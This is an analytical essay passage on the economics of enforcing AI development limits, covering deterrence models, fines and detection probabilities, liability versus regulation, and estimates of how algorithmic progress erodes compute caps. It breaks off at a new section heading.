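# Enforcing Limits on AI Development: Compute Limits, Algorithmic Progress and the Economics of Deterrence

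## How the economics of enforcement works

The economics of law enforcement studies how often the authorities must catch people who break a rule, how heavily they must punish them, and how much the effort is worth. Economists developed it to study theft, tax evasion and pollution, but the same reasoning applies to limits on the development of artificial intelligence. Governments already restrict exports of advanced chips, and some laws attach duties to the training of very large models. Researchers and campaigners have proposed much stricter measures, up to an international ceiling on the size of training runs. Any such limit fails if a company or a country can expect to gain more than it loses by breaking it. Which limits governments can enforce at an acceptable cost depends largely on what the limits apply to.

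### The inputs, and how visible they are

Developers make an AI model by running a learning procedure over large amounts of data on many chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists compute, data and algorithms as the three technical inputs and adds that all three depend on skilled people.

*Compute* means both the computing power used to develop or run AI systems and the chips that supply it. A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and analysts measure the size of a training run in total FLOP. They measure chip capacity in *H100-equivalents* so that they can add up chips of different makes and ages. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a data-center chip from 2022. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, so 10,000 of them, working at 40 percent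 of that rate for 100 days, complete about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

*Algorithms* are the methods, written as source code, that determine a model's design and how it learns from data. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. The next section estimates the rate of this improvement. Training produces the *model weights*, the file of numbers needed to run the model.

Compute is much easier for an outsider to see than data, algorithms or weights. Training at the frontier takes thousands of specialized chips, usually in one large data center that draws a great deal of power. Regulators can count the chips, and suppliers can refuse to sell them. A handful of firms dominate chip design, advanced lithography and fabrication, so a government has only a few companies to monitor. Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing compute on these properties. Data, algorithms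 and weights lack them, and copying them costs almost nothing and leaves the owner with the original.

Algorithms are probably the hardest to monitor. Sastry and colleagues note that the Transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, was developed with about as much data and compute as researchers already had. An inspector monitoring data centers that year would have had no particular reason to look at that project. Monitoring compute can also miss some specialized systems that do impressive and possibly dangerous things with far less compute than a frontier model needs.

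### When breaking a rule pays

The standard model of enforcement goes back to *Crime and Punishment*, an essay by the Chicago economist Gary Becker (1974, first published in 1968). Becker assumed that people break a rule when they expect to do better that way than by using their time and money elsewhere, and he set aside theories about criminal types.

Take a company that would gain *g* by breaking a limit, compared with what it would earn by complying. With probability *p* the authorities find the violation and impose a sanction. This *p* is the detection probability. The sanction costs the company *s*, whether in fines or in something else that one can express in money. Multiply the two and the result is the expected sanction, *ps*. A company that cares only about its average outcome will comply when

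ps ≥ g.

In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) gives the example of a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction, which deters about as well as a certain loss of $100.

Turning the condition round gives the *required detection probability*, the lowest *p* at which the violation stops paying. It comes in two forms. If the violator keeps the gain even after the authorities catch it, the condition is

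p ≥ g / s.

If the authorities also take the gain away, the violator enjoys *g* only when it escapes. It then expects (1 − p)g from escaping and loses *ps* from getting caught, and the violation stops paying when

p ≥ g / (g + s).

Suppose a forbidden training run is worth $100 million to a company. The table gives the required detection probability for fines of various sizes.

| Fine | Company keeps the gain | Authorities take the gain away |
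|---|---|---|
| $1 million | no probability is high enough | 99% |
| $50 million | no probability is high enough | 67% |
| $100 million | 100% | 50% |
| $300 million | 33% | 25% |
| $1 billion | 10% | 9% |

If a company gains $100 million from a violation, a $300 million fine deters it only if the authorities catch at least one violation in three. A $1 million fine cannot deter the company even if they catch every violation, because it still keeps $99 million. Confiscating the gain as well as imposing a fine helps most when fines are small, and hardly matters once the fine is ten times the gain.

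In AI, however, the authorities can often confiscate only part of the gain from a violation. They can seize chips and order a company to delete a model, but its engineers will keep what they learned in training it, and the authorities will rarely be sure that no copy of the weights survives. For many AI violations, the stricter first formula is therefore safer to plan with.

The detection probability is also lower than it looks, because several steps must all succeed. Nagin's *Deterrence* describes the certainty of punishment in criminal justice as the chance of arrest multiplied by the chance of conviction after arrest, and so on through later steps. For a hidden data center, the steps might be finding the site, proving what ran there, and getting a court or a government to act. If their chances are 60, 70 and 50 percent, the chance that all three succeed is 21 percent, below the one in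 three that a $300 million fine requires.

The chance of being caught grows the longer a violation continues. If an offender runs a risk *p* on each of *n* occasions, Stigler observes, the chance of at least one conviction is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A secret data center with a 10 percent chance of discovery each year has a 41 percent chance over five years. The formula assumes that the years are independent, which overstates the chance of discovery, since a site that escaped the first search is probably harder than average to find. Still, inspectors have more chances to detect a violation that must continue for years than a single act, such as copying a file of weights.

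### What the regulator should choose

A government could in principle raise *p* close to one. Stigler supposes that with enough policemen a society could identify almost every speeding car, but says that none does so because "enforcement is costly." A government therefore has to aim for a degree of compliance that is worth the cost of achieving it.

Becker writes the total loss from violations as the sum of the harm they do minus the violators' gain, the cost of catching and convicting violators, and the social cost of punishment. A fine moves money from the violator to the public, so its net cost to society is near zero apart from the expense of collection. Prison takes years of the prisoner's life, and everyone else has to pay for the guards and buildings.

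The best-known result in the field follows from this. If violators respond only to the product *ps*, a government can halve *p*, double *s*, and deter just as much with fewer inspectors, and it can then repeat the step. If each percentage point of detection costs $2 million a year, deterring the $100 million violation with a $300 million fine requires a 33% chance of detection and costs about $67 million a year. With a $3 billion fine, it requires a 3.3% chance and costs under $7 million. On these assumptions, the cheapest policy is a tiny chance of a ruinous fine. Becker thought the same reasoning helped explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few criminals but punished them severely.

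The law-and-economics scholars A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell put the regulator's problem in the form that much of the field now uses. Let each violation do harm *h*, let detection at rate *p* cost *c(p)*, and let *w* be the most that a violator can pay. The regulator chooses *p* and *s* to maximize

(sum of g − h over the violations that still occur) − c(p), with s no greater than w.

For a given detection probability *p*, the best fine is *h/p*, where *h* is the harm. If a violation does $150 million of harm and the authorities catch a third of violators, the fine should be $450 million, which makes the expected fine equal to the harm. A company that would gain $100 million from the violation then complies, while one that would gain $200 million violates and pays, on average, for the harm. When the regulator can also choose *p*, it will usually set the expected fine slightly below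 the harm, because the last few violations that more inspection would prevent are those whose gain nearly equals their harm, and preventing them achieves too little to justify the inspectors' salaries.

Stigler objected to counting an offender's gain as a benefit, and asked what evidence there was that society values the enjoyment of a murder or an arson. The objection is weaker for AI limits, because a company that trains a model above a limit may produce useful medicine or software along with the risk, and a sensible accounting would include both. It is strong again if the harm is a catastrophe, because no private gain offsets that. In that case the regulator wants no violations at all, and the formula *h/p* yields fines that nobody could pay.

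The harm *h* is also hard to estimate in practice. People who study AI disagree by many orders of magnitude about the harm from an unregulated training run, and a fine based on their estimates would be just as uncertain. The required detection probability depends only on the violator's gain and the largest usable sanction, which are also uncertain, but by much less. This probability shows what it would take to enforce a restriction, but it can't show whether the restriction is a good idea.

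### Why very heavy sanctions stop working

Few legal systems rely on tiny chances of enormous fines. One reason, which Becker mentioned, is that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the penalty is extreme, so raising *s* can lower *p*. Later work added several other reasons, all of which matter for AI.

The first is that violators run out of money. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed people and firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause. An injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because someone else bears the rest of the loss. His larger example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage. Raising a fine above the violator's assets adds no deterrence, so fines can work only if the probability of detection is at least *g/w*, the violator's gain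 divided by its assets. Fines cannot deter a start-up with $50 million in the bank that expects to gain $100 million from a forbidden model, even if detection is certain.

Such a violator is *judgment-proof*, and so is a rich one whose assets the court cannot reach. Examples include a foreign company with no property in the country that made the rule and a shell company that owns only a lease and some chips. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, separates violators who cannot pay from violators whom the authorities cannot catch, two problems that earlier writers had treated as one. The two problems need different remedies, because a larger fine can make up for a low chance of detection only if the violator can pay it.

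Some partial remedies exist for offenders who cannot pay what they owe. Prison works on people without money. Shavell also found that the problem is milder where a firm that takes proper care is not liable at all, since modest spending on care then removes its liability instead of only making it less likely. Insurance adds a party that can pay more, but he showed that firms with few assets have little reason to buy it, because part of the premium would cover losses they would never have had to pay. And where an insurer cannot observe how careful its client is, coverage may make the client more careless.

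A regulator may also be able to strengthen deterrence by choosing whom to penalize. In ordinary models, it makes no difference which member of a firm pays the penalty, because the members can divide it among themselves by contract. Pommey (2026) shows that this no longer holds when people inside the firm are judgment-proof, meaning they can't pay the full penalty, and that in some cases the regulator should put the entire penalty on the principal who hired them. An engineer who starts a forbidden training run could never pay a fine comparable to the run's value, but the employer might be able to.

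The second problem with maximal sanctions is that they remove *marginal deterrence*, the incentive to commit a lesser violation instead of a greater one. In Stigler's example, a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. Suppose a law imposes the same $300 million fine on every training run above a compute cap. A company that has decided to go 10 percent over the cap then has no legal reason to stop there, and a larger run is probably worth more to it. Larger runs are easier to detect, which restores some of the lost incentive but not all of it. Stigler concluded that both penalties and the chance of detection should rise with the size of the offense.

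Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png later modeled enforcement when inspectors monitor large and small offenses at the same rate and can vary only the punishment. They found that penalties should rise with the harm and that the most minor acts should be legal. This is a reasonable argument for allowing small training runs, even apart from the cost of inspecting them.

Heavy sanctions also make hiding worthwhile. Arun Malik studied violators who can spend money to lower their chance of detection, and showed that the highest possible fine may no longer be the best. Under a $300 million fine, a violator who lowers the detection probability by one percentage point saves $3 million on average, and will spend up to that amount to do it. Under a $3 billion fine, the same reduction is worth $30 million, which can justify spreading chips over many small sites or routing purchases through several countries.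 This spending is a waste for society. It also undermines the calculation that made rare detection look cheap, because that calculation held *p* fixed while *s* went up tenfold.

Finally, the authorities make mistakes. Png examined courts that sometimes punish the innocent and sometimes acquit the guilty, and found that both errors weaken the incentive to comply. Let *e* be the chance that a law-abiding company suffers the sanction anyway. What deters the company is now the difference between the two risks, so the condition becomes (p − e)s ≥ g and the required detection probability rises to

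p ≥ e + g / s.

With a 5 percent rate of wrongful punishment, deterring the $100 million violation with a $300 million fine requires a detection probability of 38 percent instead of 33. Lawful companies face an expected loss of $15 million, and any whose honest profit is smaller will leave the business. A $3 billion fine raises that expected loss to $150 million, at which point a university or a weather service might reasonably decide to give up its large computer.

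Stigler counted the legal costs of innocent people as part of the cost of enforcement, and complained that agencies have no reason to count them. He cited the US Federal Trade Commission, which reported that in fiscal 1966 it had inspected 12,625 plants and settled 213 cases to enforce accurate labeling of furs and textiles. These figures do not show whether the right number of inspections was half as many or twice as many. Similarly, the number of data centers an AI regulator had visited would not show whether it should have visited more or fewer.

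### Rules in advance or liability afterwards

The sanctions discussed so far apply when a developer breaks a rule. A government could instead wait until a model does damage and make the developer pay for it. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four considerations for choosing between regulation and liability: whether the regulator or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the private party could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

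*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) describes a party choosing how much to spend on care. Ideally, the party would weigh the cost of care against the full harm an accident would do. Under liability, it instead weighs that cost against the chance of a lawsuit multiplied by the harm or its own assets, whichever is less. Suppose an AI developer has $1 billion in assets and its model could do $10 billion of damage, which victims would have a 50% chance of tracing back to it. The developer will act as though the damage were $500 million, a twentieth of the true figure.

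Regulation avoids that dilution, but the regulator in the model does not know which parties are dangerous and has to set one standard for all, which is too strict for the safe ones and too lax for the risky ones. Regulation therefore does better when assets or the chance of a suit are low, or when the regulated parties are much alike, while liability does better when parties differ a lot and can pay. In the wide range between these cases, Shavell finds that using both beats using either alone. The standard should then be somewhat lower than it would be without liability, because fear of lawsuits pushes the riskier parties to exceed it. If incentives under liability are weak enough, liability adds nothing and regulation should be used alone.

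The case for regulating in advance applies fairly well to the worst outcomes that people fear from AI, because the damage could exceed the wealth of any company and a large enough disaster might leave no functioning court. However, developers know far more about their own models than a regulator does, and a single standard based on training compute covers harmless models and misses some dangerous ones. Liability looks adequate for everyday harms, such as those from a defective product, where victims can identify the maker and the maker can pay.

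Shavell assumes full compliance in his model, meaning that parties must meet the regulatory standard before they may engage in the activity at all. That is reasonable for a nuclear plant, which nobody can build in secret. For a rule about AI, the assumption holds only where the regulator can observe what companies do. Elsewhere, the rule needs its own detection probability and sanction, and the condition *ps ≥ g* applies again. A company too poor to pay for the harm may also be too poor to pay the fine for skipping the safety test.

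Prior regulation still has one advantage in such cases because it lets the authorities stop a violation while it is under way. They can cut off chips or power, which works as well on a bankrupt company as on a rich one. This advantage is largest for limits on compute and small for limits on algorithms. By the time anyone has evidence of forbidden research on algorithms, the result probably already exists.

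### Certainty and severity in practice

In the basic model, a 10 percent rise in *p* has the same effect as a 10 percent rise in *s*, but the evidence on crime does not fit this. Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University who published an influential review of the subject in 2013, concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters crime and that the severity of the punishment matters much less. He sets aside many older studies partly because they could not separate cause from effect. Harsher sentencing can lower crime, but high crime can also lead to harsher sentencing. He puts most weight on five studies with better designs.

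Two of the five studies compared young people just below and above the age of adult criminal responsibility, when punishment becomes harsher. In Florida, offending did not drop measurably when people turned 18. In a national survey, young men who reached the age of majority raised their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft by about 5 percentage points, but there was no convincing sign that they changed their behavior. Another study found no apparent deterrent effect in Richmond, Virginia, where federal prosecution led to much longer sentences for gun crime.

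California's "three strikes" law did have a deterrent effect. People with two qualifying convictions, who faced 25 years or more for a third, had arrest rates about 20 percent lower than similar people with only one, though the extra years in prison probably cost far more than the avoided crimes were worth. The fifth study was a randomized trial with people who had not paid court fines. Those who faced a short but nearly certain jail term paid, an effect the experimenters called "the miracle of the cells." Nagin concludes that certainty deters only if the consequence is unpleasant, though it need not be very unpleasant.

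Other reviews agree on the broad pattern. In *Criminal Deterrence*, Chalfin and McCrary (2017) reviewed mainly the preceding twenty years of economic research and found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to decent legal jobs, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of sentences. The US National Institute of Justice's advice to lawmakers, *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), begins with the point that the certainty of being caught is "vastly more powerful" than the punishment. It draws on Nagin's 2013 essay, so it adds authority to his conclusion but no new evidence.

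There are at least two explanations for the pattern, and they have different implications for AI. Becker showed that offenders who respond more to *p* than to *s* must, within his model, enjoy risk. If so, the finding is about people with that preference. Nagin points instead to the informal consequences of arrest. Someone who is arrested may lose a job and the respect of friends whatever the sentence, so these losses depend on getting caught and hardly at all on the penalty. He also thinks that severity has diminishing returns, so that the first months in prison deter people but a twentieth year adds almost no further deterrence.

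How much of this carries over to companies? All five studies concern individuals, and in all five the threat was jail. A company that plans a training run for months, with lawyers and accountants in the room, comes much closer to Becker's calculating offender than a teenager who steals a car. An extra decade on a long sentence also lies far in the future, whereas an extra billion dollars on a fine falls due at once. I would not be surprised

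 if the size of a fine mattered a good deal more to companies than the length of a sentence does to burglars, as long as they can pay it.

The lesson about certainty probably carries over better. Companies also face informal sanctions, since a proven violation may drive away customers, investors and the chip suppliers they need for their next model, and those losses begin with exposure, before any fine. But much depends on who makes the decision. A manager who stands to gain a large bonus from a successful model, and to lose at most a job if the authorities uncover the violation, has different incentives from the shareholders. A high chance of personal consequences may deter that manager more than a tenfold increase in the company's fine.

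States are a harder case, and studies of street crime offer little guidance on them. No court has the power to collect a fine from a government. Other governments have to impose the sanction, by cutting off trade or chips or, in the extreme, by sabotage and force, and each of these also hurts whoever imposes it. A government may value a lead in AI more than anything its rivals are willing to take away, in which case *g/s* is greater than one and no amount of inspection will deter it. Even if the threatened sanction is large enough, the weakest step in enforcement may be the last one, when other governments have the proof and must decide whether to act.

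## How better algorithms weaken a limit on compute

Governments that cap training compute are worried about what the trained model can do. They limit compute because it is visible and because a model's capability has historically depended on it. But methods and data keep improving, so a cap that prevents developers from training a dangerous model today may allow them to train it in a few years.

### Effective compute

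Analysts describe the combined effect of chips and ideas as *effective compute*, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency:

E = A × C.

Here *C* is the number of FLOP in a training run, and *A* measures how far methods have improved since some base year. If methods are four times as efficient as they were in 2023, a run of 10^25 FLOP is equivalent to a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP with 2023 methods. *A* also includes improvements in data, although most people call all of it algorithmic progress.

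*From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies three trends to estimate how fast effective compute grows. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute and developers spend about 2.5 times as many dollars, so compute grows almost fourfold. Algorithms also become about three times as efficient, which brings the growth in effective compute to roughly elevenfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates somewhat faster growth in compute, about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models, and a two- to sixfold annual improvement in algorithmic efficiency.

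If a treaty froze the size of the largest training run, effective compute would grow threefold a year instead of elevenfold, on the first set of figures. Measured in doublings per year, that is 45 percent of the old pace. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the figure is 64 percent. So even a freeze that everyone obeyed might slow AI by only a third to a half. This assumes that algorithms would improve just as fast without more compute, which researchers dispute.

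The same arithmetic shows how quickly a fixed cap goes out of date. If a capability takes *C* FLOP today and efficiency grows by a factor *a* each year, then after *t* years it takes

C / a^t.

If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of *a* each year, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold in ln 10 / ln *a* years. That is about 2.1 years at 3× a year, one year at 10×, and under seven months at 60×.

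Suppose training a model takes 10,000 H100s running for 100 days. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, 100 chips could do the same job in the same time after 4.2 years. At 10× a year, this takes two years, and at 60×, about thirteen and a half months. Only states and rich companies can assemble 10,000 such chips, but thousands of firms could afford 100, and many of them would be too poor to pay a large fine. Inspectors would also be much less likely to detect 100 chips than 10,000.

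Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, distinguishes two problems that better algorithms create. At monitored sites, the government has to keep lowering the cap, because otherwise developers could train a dangerous model without exceeding it. At unmonitored sites, clusters that were once too small to train such a model become large enough. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that favors stopping frontier development, thinks that limits on compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough. If the number of chips needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, it drops from 10,000 to one in 8.4 years; if it falls by a factor of 10, this takes four years. A government can delay the problem by inspecting smaller and smaller clusters, but each step brings in more hospitals, universities and ordinary businesses that it does not want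 to regulate.

### Estimates of the rate

Most discussions start from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), it found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7× a year, usually rounded to 3×, with a range of 1.8× to 6.3×. A 2022 study of image recognition found a similar halving time of nine months.

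These figures are historical, and the language-model estimate covers only *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow pretraining with a great deal of *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. The estimate excludes any gains they have made in that later stage.

Parker Whitfill also objected to the statistics. The model of Ho and colleagues treats all laboratories as having equally good software at any given date. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, the calculation can't properly separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods. Anson Ho, the lead author, called this objection potentially devastating in a 2026 newsletter for the research group Epoch AI, and accepted that the true growth rate might be as low as a ninth of the estimate.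 The same bias could also mean that the true rate is higher than the estimate.

Ho's newsletter surveys the rest of the literature, which uses two methods. One is to fit a model like the one from 2024. The other is to pick a capability level, find the least compute anyone had used to reach it at each date, and draw a line through the points. There are often only a handful of points, and this method has produced figures as absurd as 30,000× a year. The error bars across the published estimates run from about 1.1× to 300×. Ho's best guess for all training, including the later stages, is 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 50×, though Ho admits this guess might change from day to day.

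The highest figure in common use comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), which drew such lines for models released from 2023 to 2025. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from an index of benchmarks, then averaged the slopes for different capability levels using subjective weights. The weighted average is about 60× a year, but the median slope is 16×. Scher expects about 20× for the coming year, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 200×.

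Scher's figures describe how quickly followers can reach a capability level that someone else has already reached. That is the right quantity for enforcement, since a government that bans a known capability needs to know how soon a small violator could reproduce it. However, followers get help from the leaders by copying published methods and can also train on the output of stronger models (both discussed in the later sections on research bans and model weights). If a cap stopped the leaders, this help would gradually diminish, so 60× probably overstates what a violator could manage after several years of effective restraint.

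Ho also gives a reason to doubt the high rates. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart. At 10× a year, the later model should have been about a million times more efficient, yet the two have broadly similar designs. Better data may explain part of the gap. A few inventions may also save more compute the more compute a developer uses.

### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the second explanation in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They ran experiments to try to account for the gain of roughly 22,000× between 2012 and 2023 implied by Ho and colleagues' estimate.

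They began with *ablations*, removing one improvement at a time from a small model and measuring how much extra compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the changes they tested, to things like normalization and the optimizer, each cut the compute needed by less than half. Together, the tested improvements made a modern Transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network most language researchers used before the Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7×, so the improvements partly overlap. Published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into units, and "mixture-of-experts" designs, which run only part of the network at a time, bring the total to about 76×, still a factor of 290 short of 22,000×.

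The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and measured how the prediction error of each type fell as compute rose. After subtracting the error that no model can remove, they found

LSTM: error ∝ C^(−0.067)
Transformer: error ∝ C^(−0.093).

The small difference between the exponents has a larger effect as compute grows. To match a Transformer trained with *C* FLOP, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, so it becomes about 2.4 times larger with every tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9× at a high error level to 29× at a lower one. A Transformer without the refinements made after 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, almost as steep as the modern one, so most of the difference in exponents seems to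 come from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data. A widely used 2020 recipe, called Kaplan scaling after its lead author, put most of any increase in compute into model size. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, a rule now called Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues used the scaling formulas to calculate the gain from this change instead of measuring it. For large models, this gain increases as compute grows.

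They extended both curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the compute of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the move from LSTMs to Transformers gives a gain of 352×, the new division between model and data gives 3.7×, and everything else gives 2.6×. The product is about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. Because the gains multiply, it is fair to compare their shares by logarithm, and the two scale-dependent changes then account for 88 percent of the reconstructed total. The older estimate is still 6.5 times as large, and data or many small inventions might account for the difference.

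The LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation assumes the curve holds over another five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the exponents by 25 percent while holding the curves to their measured values at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they held a different part of the formula fixed, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The two algorithmic changes accounted for most of the gain under either method, so the finding that scale matters is more reliable than the figure of 3,360×. Both also depend on whether the LSTMs were tuned as well as they could have been. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and far less time on LSTMs.

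Some further evidence comes from a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) analyzed the winning entries and found an improvement consistent with 1.6× a year since 2019. The contest fixes the training data, and adding a rough allowance for better data raises the figure to about 2.2×. The earlier experiments imply 1.58× a year at around 10^18 FLOP, nearly the same as the contest's 1.6×. Gundlach calls the agreement suspiciously close, and the two studies differ by more than a factor of two for 2019 to 2023, the years they both cover.

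| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly factor | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 2.1 years |
| Anson Ho, Epoch AI | All training, best guess in 2026 | 10× (2× to 50×) | 1 year (7 months to 3.3 years) |
| Scher, weighted average | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 60× | under 7 months |
| Scher, median | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16× | 10 months |
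| Gundlach and colleagues | Reconstruction at 2023 scale | 2.1× | 3.1 years |
| Gundlach | Small models, fixed data | 1.6× | 4.9 years |

Running a finished model is also getting cheaper. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark result fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To estimate how much of this came from better algorithms, they looked only at models that anyone can download, which limits the effect of competition on prices, and divided out the falling price of hardware. That left about 3× a year. These gains let a violator do more with a few chips once a forbidden model is trained, though they don't help train it.

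### Why this could make a cap last longer

If the largest gains depend on scale, part of what looks like progress in algorithms is really growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of Transformers that use the same methods but get larger every year. Their efficiency improves by about 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. A cap on compute that stopped these models from growing would also stop the yearly improvement measured against the LSTM.

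A cap might also slow the invention of better algorithms. An idea that helps a lot at large scale may look mediocre in a small experiment, and researchers who can't run the large one may drop it. The smallest hidden clusters would gain the least from others' discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress at 10^16 FLOP was perhaps 20× over about a decade, less than the 32× they attribute to Moore's law over ten years.

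If the requirement fell by only 1.6× a year, the step from 10,000 chips to 100 would take 9.8 years instead of 4.2, so a cap could outlast several governments rather than one. But scale-dependence can only slow further progress under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, because existing inventions remain available. Anyone who trains at that scale already gets the full advantage the Transformer provides there.

There are reasons not to count on 1.6×. The scaling experiments did not test data, reinforcement learning or anything invented after 2023. Epoch AI's Anson Ho points out that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. A good dataset is as easy to copy as an algorithm. Researchers have also spent the past decade looking for methods that work well with more compute, because they expected to have it,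 and under a cap they would start looking for methods that don't need it.

### Limiting the input that inspectors can see

Environmental economists have studied a similar problem. A tax on measured emissions would lead people to drive less and fit cleaner equipment, but metering millions of cars costs too much. Writing for the World Bank in the 1990s, Gunnar Eskeland and Shantayanan Devarajan examined *presumptive charges*. These fall on something the authorities can observe, such as fuel, on the presumption that pollution goes with it. A fuel tax makes people drive less but gives them no reason to install a catalytic converter, because the converter doesn't lower the tax. Eskeland and Devarajan therefore favored combining such charges with vehicle standards.

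A cap on compute is worse in this respect than the fuel tax, which only fails to encourage a helpful response. The cap encourages a harmful one, because a developer who can't buy more chips will put the money into better algorithms.

In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed the general problem for employees with several tasks. An employer who pays only for the task that is easy to measure will get more of it and less of the others, as when teachers who earn bonuses for test scores neglect what the tests don't measure. Sometimes the employer does better with weaker incentives, or with direct rules about how employees spend their time. The best approach depends largely on whether the tasks compete or help each other.

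Suppose a developer wants to reach a certain level of effective compute, and doubling its research spending doubles its algorithmic efficiency. The cheapest approach is to spend equally on compute and research, say $100 million on each. If a tax doubles the price of compute, the developer buys 29 percent less compute, spends 41 percent more on research, and reaches the same level for $283 million instead of $200 million. If a cap instead limits the developer to half its original compute, it can still reach that level by spending $50 million on compute and $200 million on research, which raises the total cost by 25 percent to $250 million.

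Substitution also makes the cap easier to enforce. If a developer can legally reach its goal for an extra $50 million, cheating saves it only $50 million, however valuable the model is. With a $300 million fine, a one-in-six chance of detection is enough to deter it. High compliance with a compute cap could therefore mean that developers are reaching their goals another way.

Developers would find it harder to replace compute with better algorithms if the benefit of new methods grew with scale. If it grew as quickly as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM did, a developer that lost half its compute would have to raise its research spending 2.6-fold to make up for it, instead of twofold. Compute and algorithms would then be partly complementary, in Holmström and Milgrom's terms, and a limit on one would also reduce the return to the other. A limit on compute always makes algorithms more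 attractive relative to chips, but whether developers do more research in total depends on how much that research needs large machines. A cap on the size of a single training run leaves developers free to use their chips for experiments, while a cap on total chip capacity restricts experiments too.

A tax on compute can also affect safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modeled competing developers who buy compute and divide it between performance, which helps them win the race, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts them all. Write X_p and X_s for the compute that goes to each. Then performance *p* and safety *s* are

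p = B X_p^β
s = A X_s^α p^(−θ),

where *A* and *B* are constants that measure how productive each kind of work is, and θ measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. If a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by *c*, safety changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). More compute therefore makes the world more dangerous when θ is greater than α/β. In that case, and only in that case, a higher price of compute makes identical developers safer.

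With α and β both at 0.5, cutting all compute by the same proportion improves the odds of avoiding disaster if θ is above 1 and worsens them if it is below 1. If developers halve their compute, the odds improve by 19 percent when θ is 1.5. When θ is 0.5, they get 16 percent worse, because the developers have cut their safety work as well. Nobody has good measurements of θ for advanced AI, so we can't tell from the model whether a tax would help.

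Jensen and colleagues also considered charging developers different prices for compute. A very large discount for one developer can make everyone safer, because that developer gets so far ahead that it can be careful without losing its lead. A small discount may reduce safety by pushing its rivals to be less careful. They found these results by solving the model numerically at selected values and did not prove them in general. Compute is also the model's only input, so developers can't respond to a high price by hiring researchers. If they could, a given tax would reduce performance less than the model predicts.

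In late 2026, Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss is closer to a measure of capability than compute is. Developers would cross each limit only after reaching some milestone in their ability to understand and monitor their models. Better pretraining algorithms lower the loss just as more compute does, so such a limit would cover improvements from both.

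Developers could still get around a limit on pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in a response titled *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit would push laboratories further towards reinforcement learning, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support such limits as one measure among several but warn that developers could game them. For example, they suggest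 that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, though it would presumably do badly at predicting ordinary text.

### Faster research and a delayed training run

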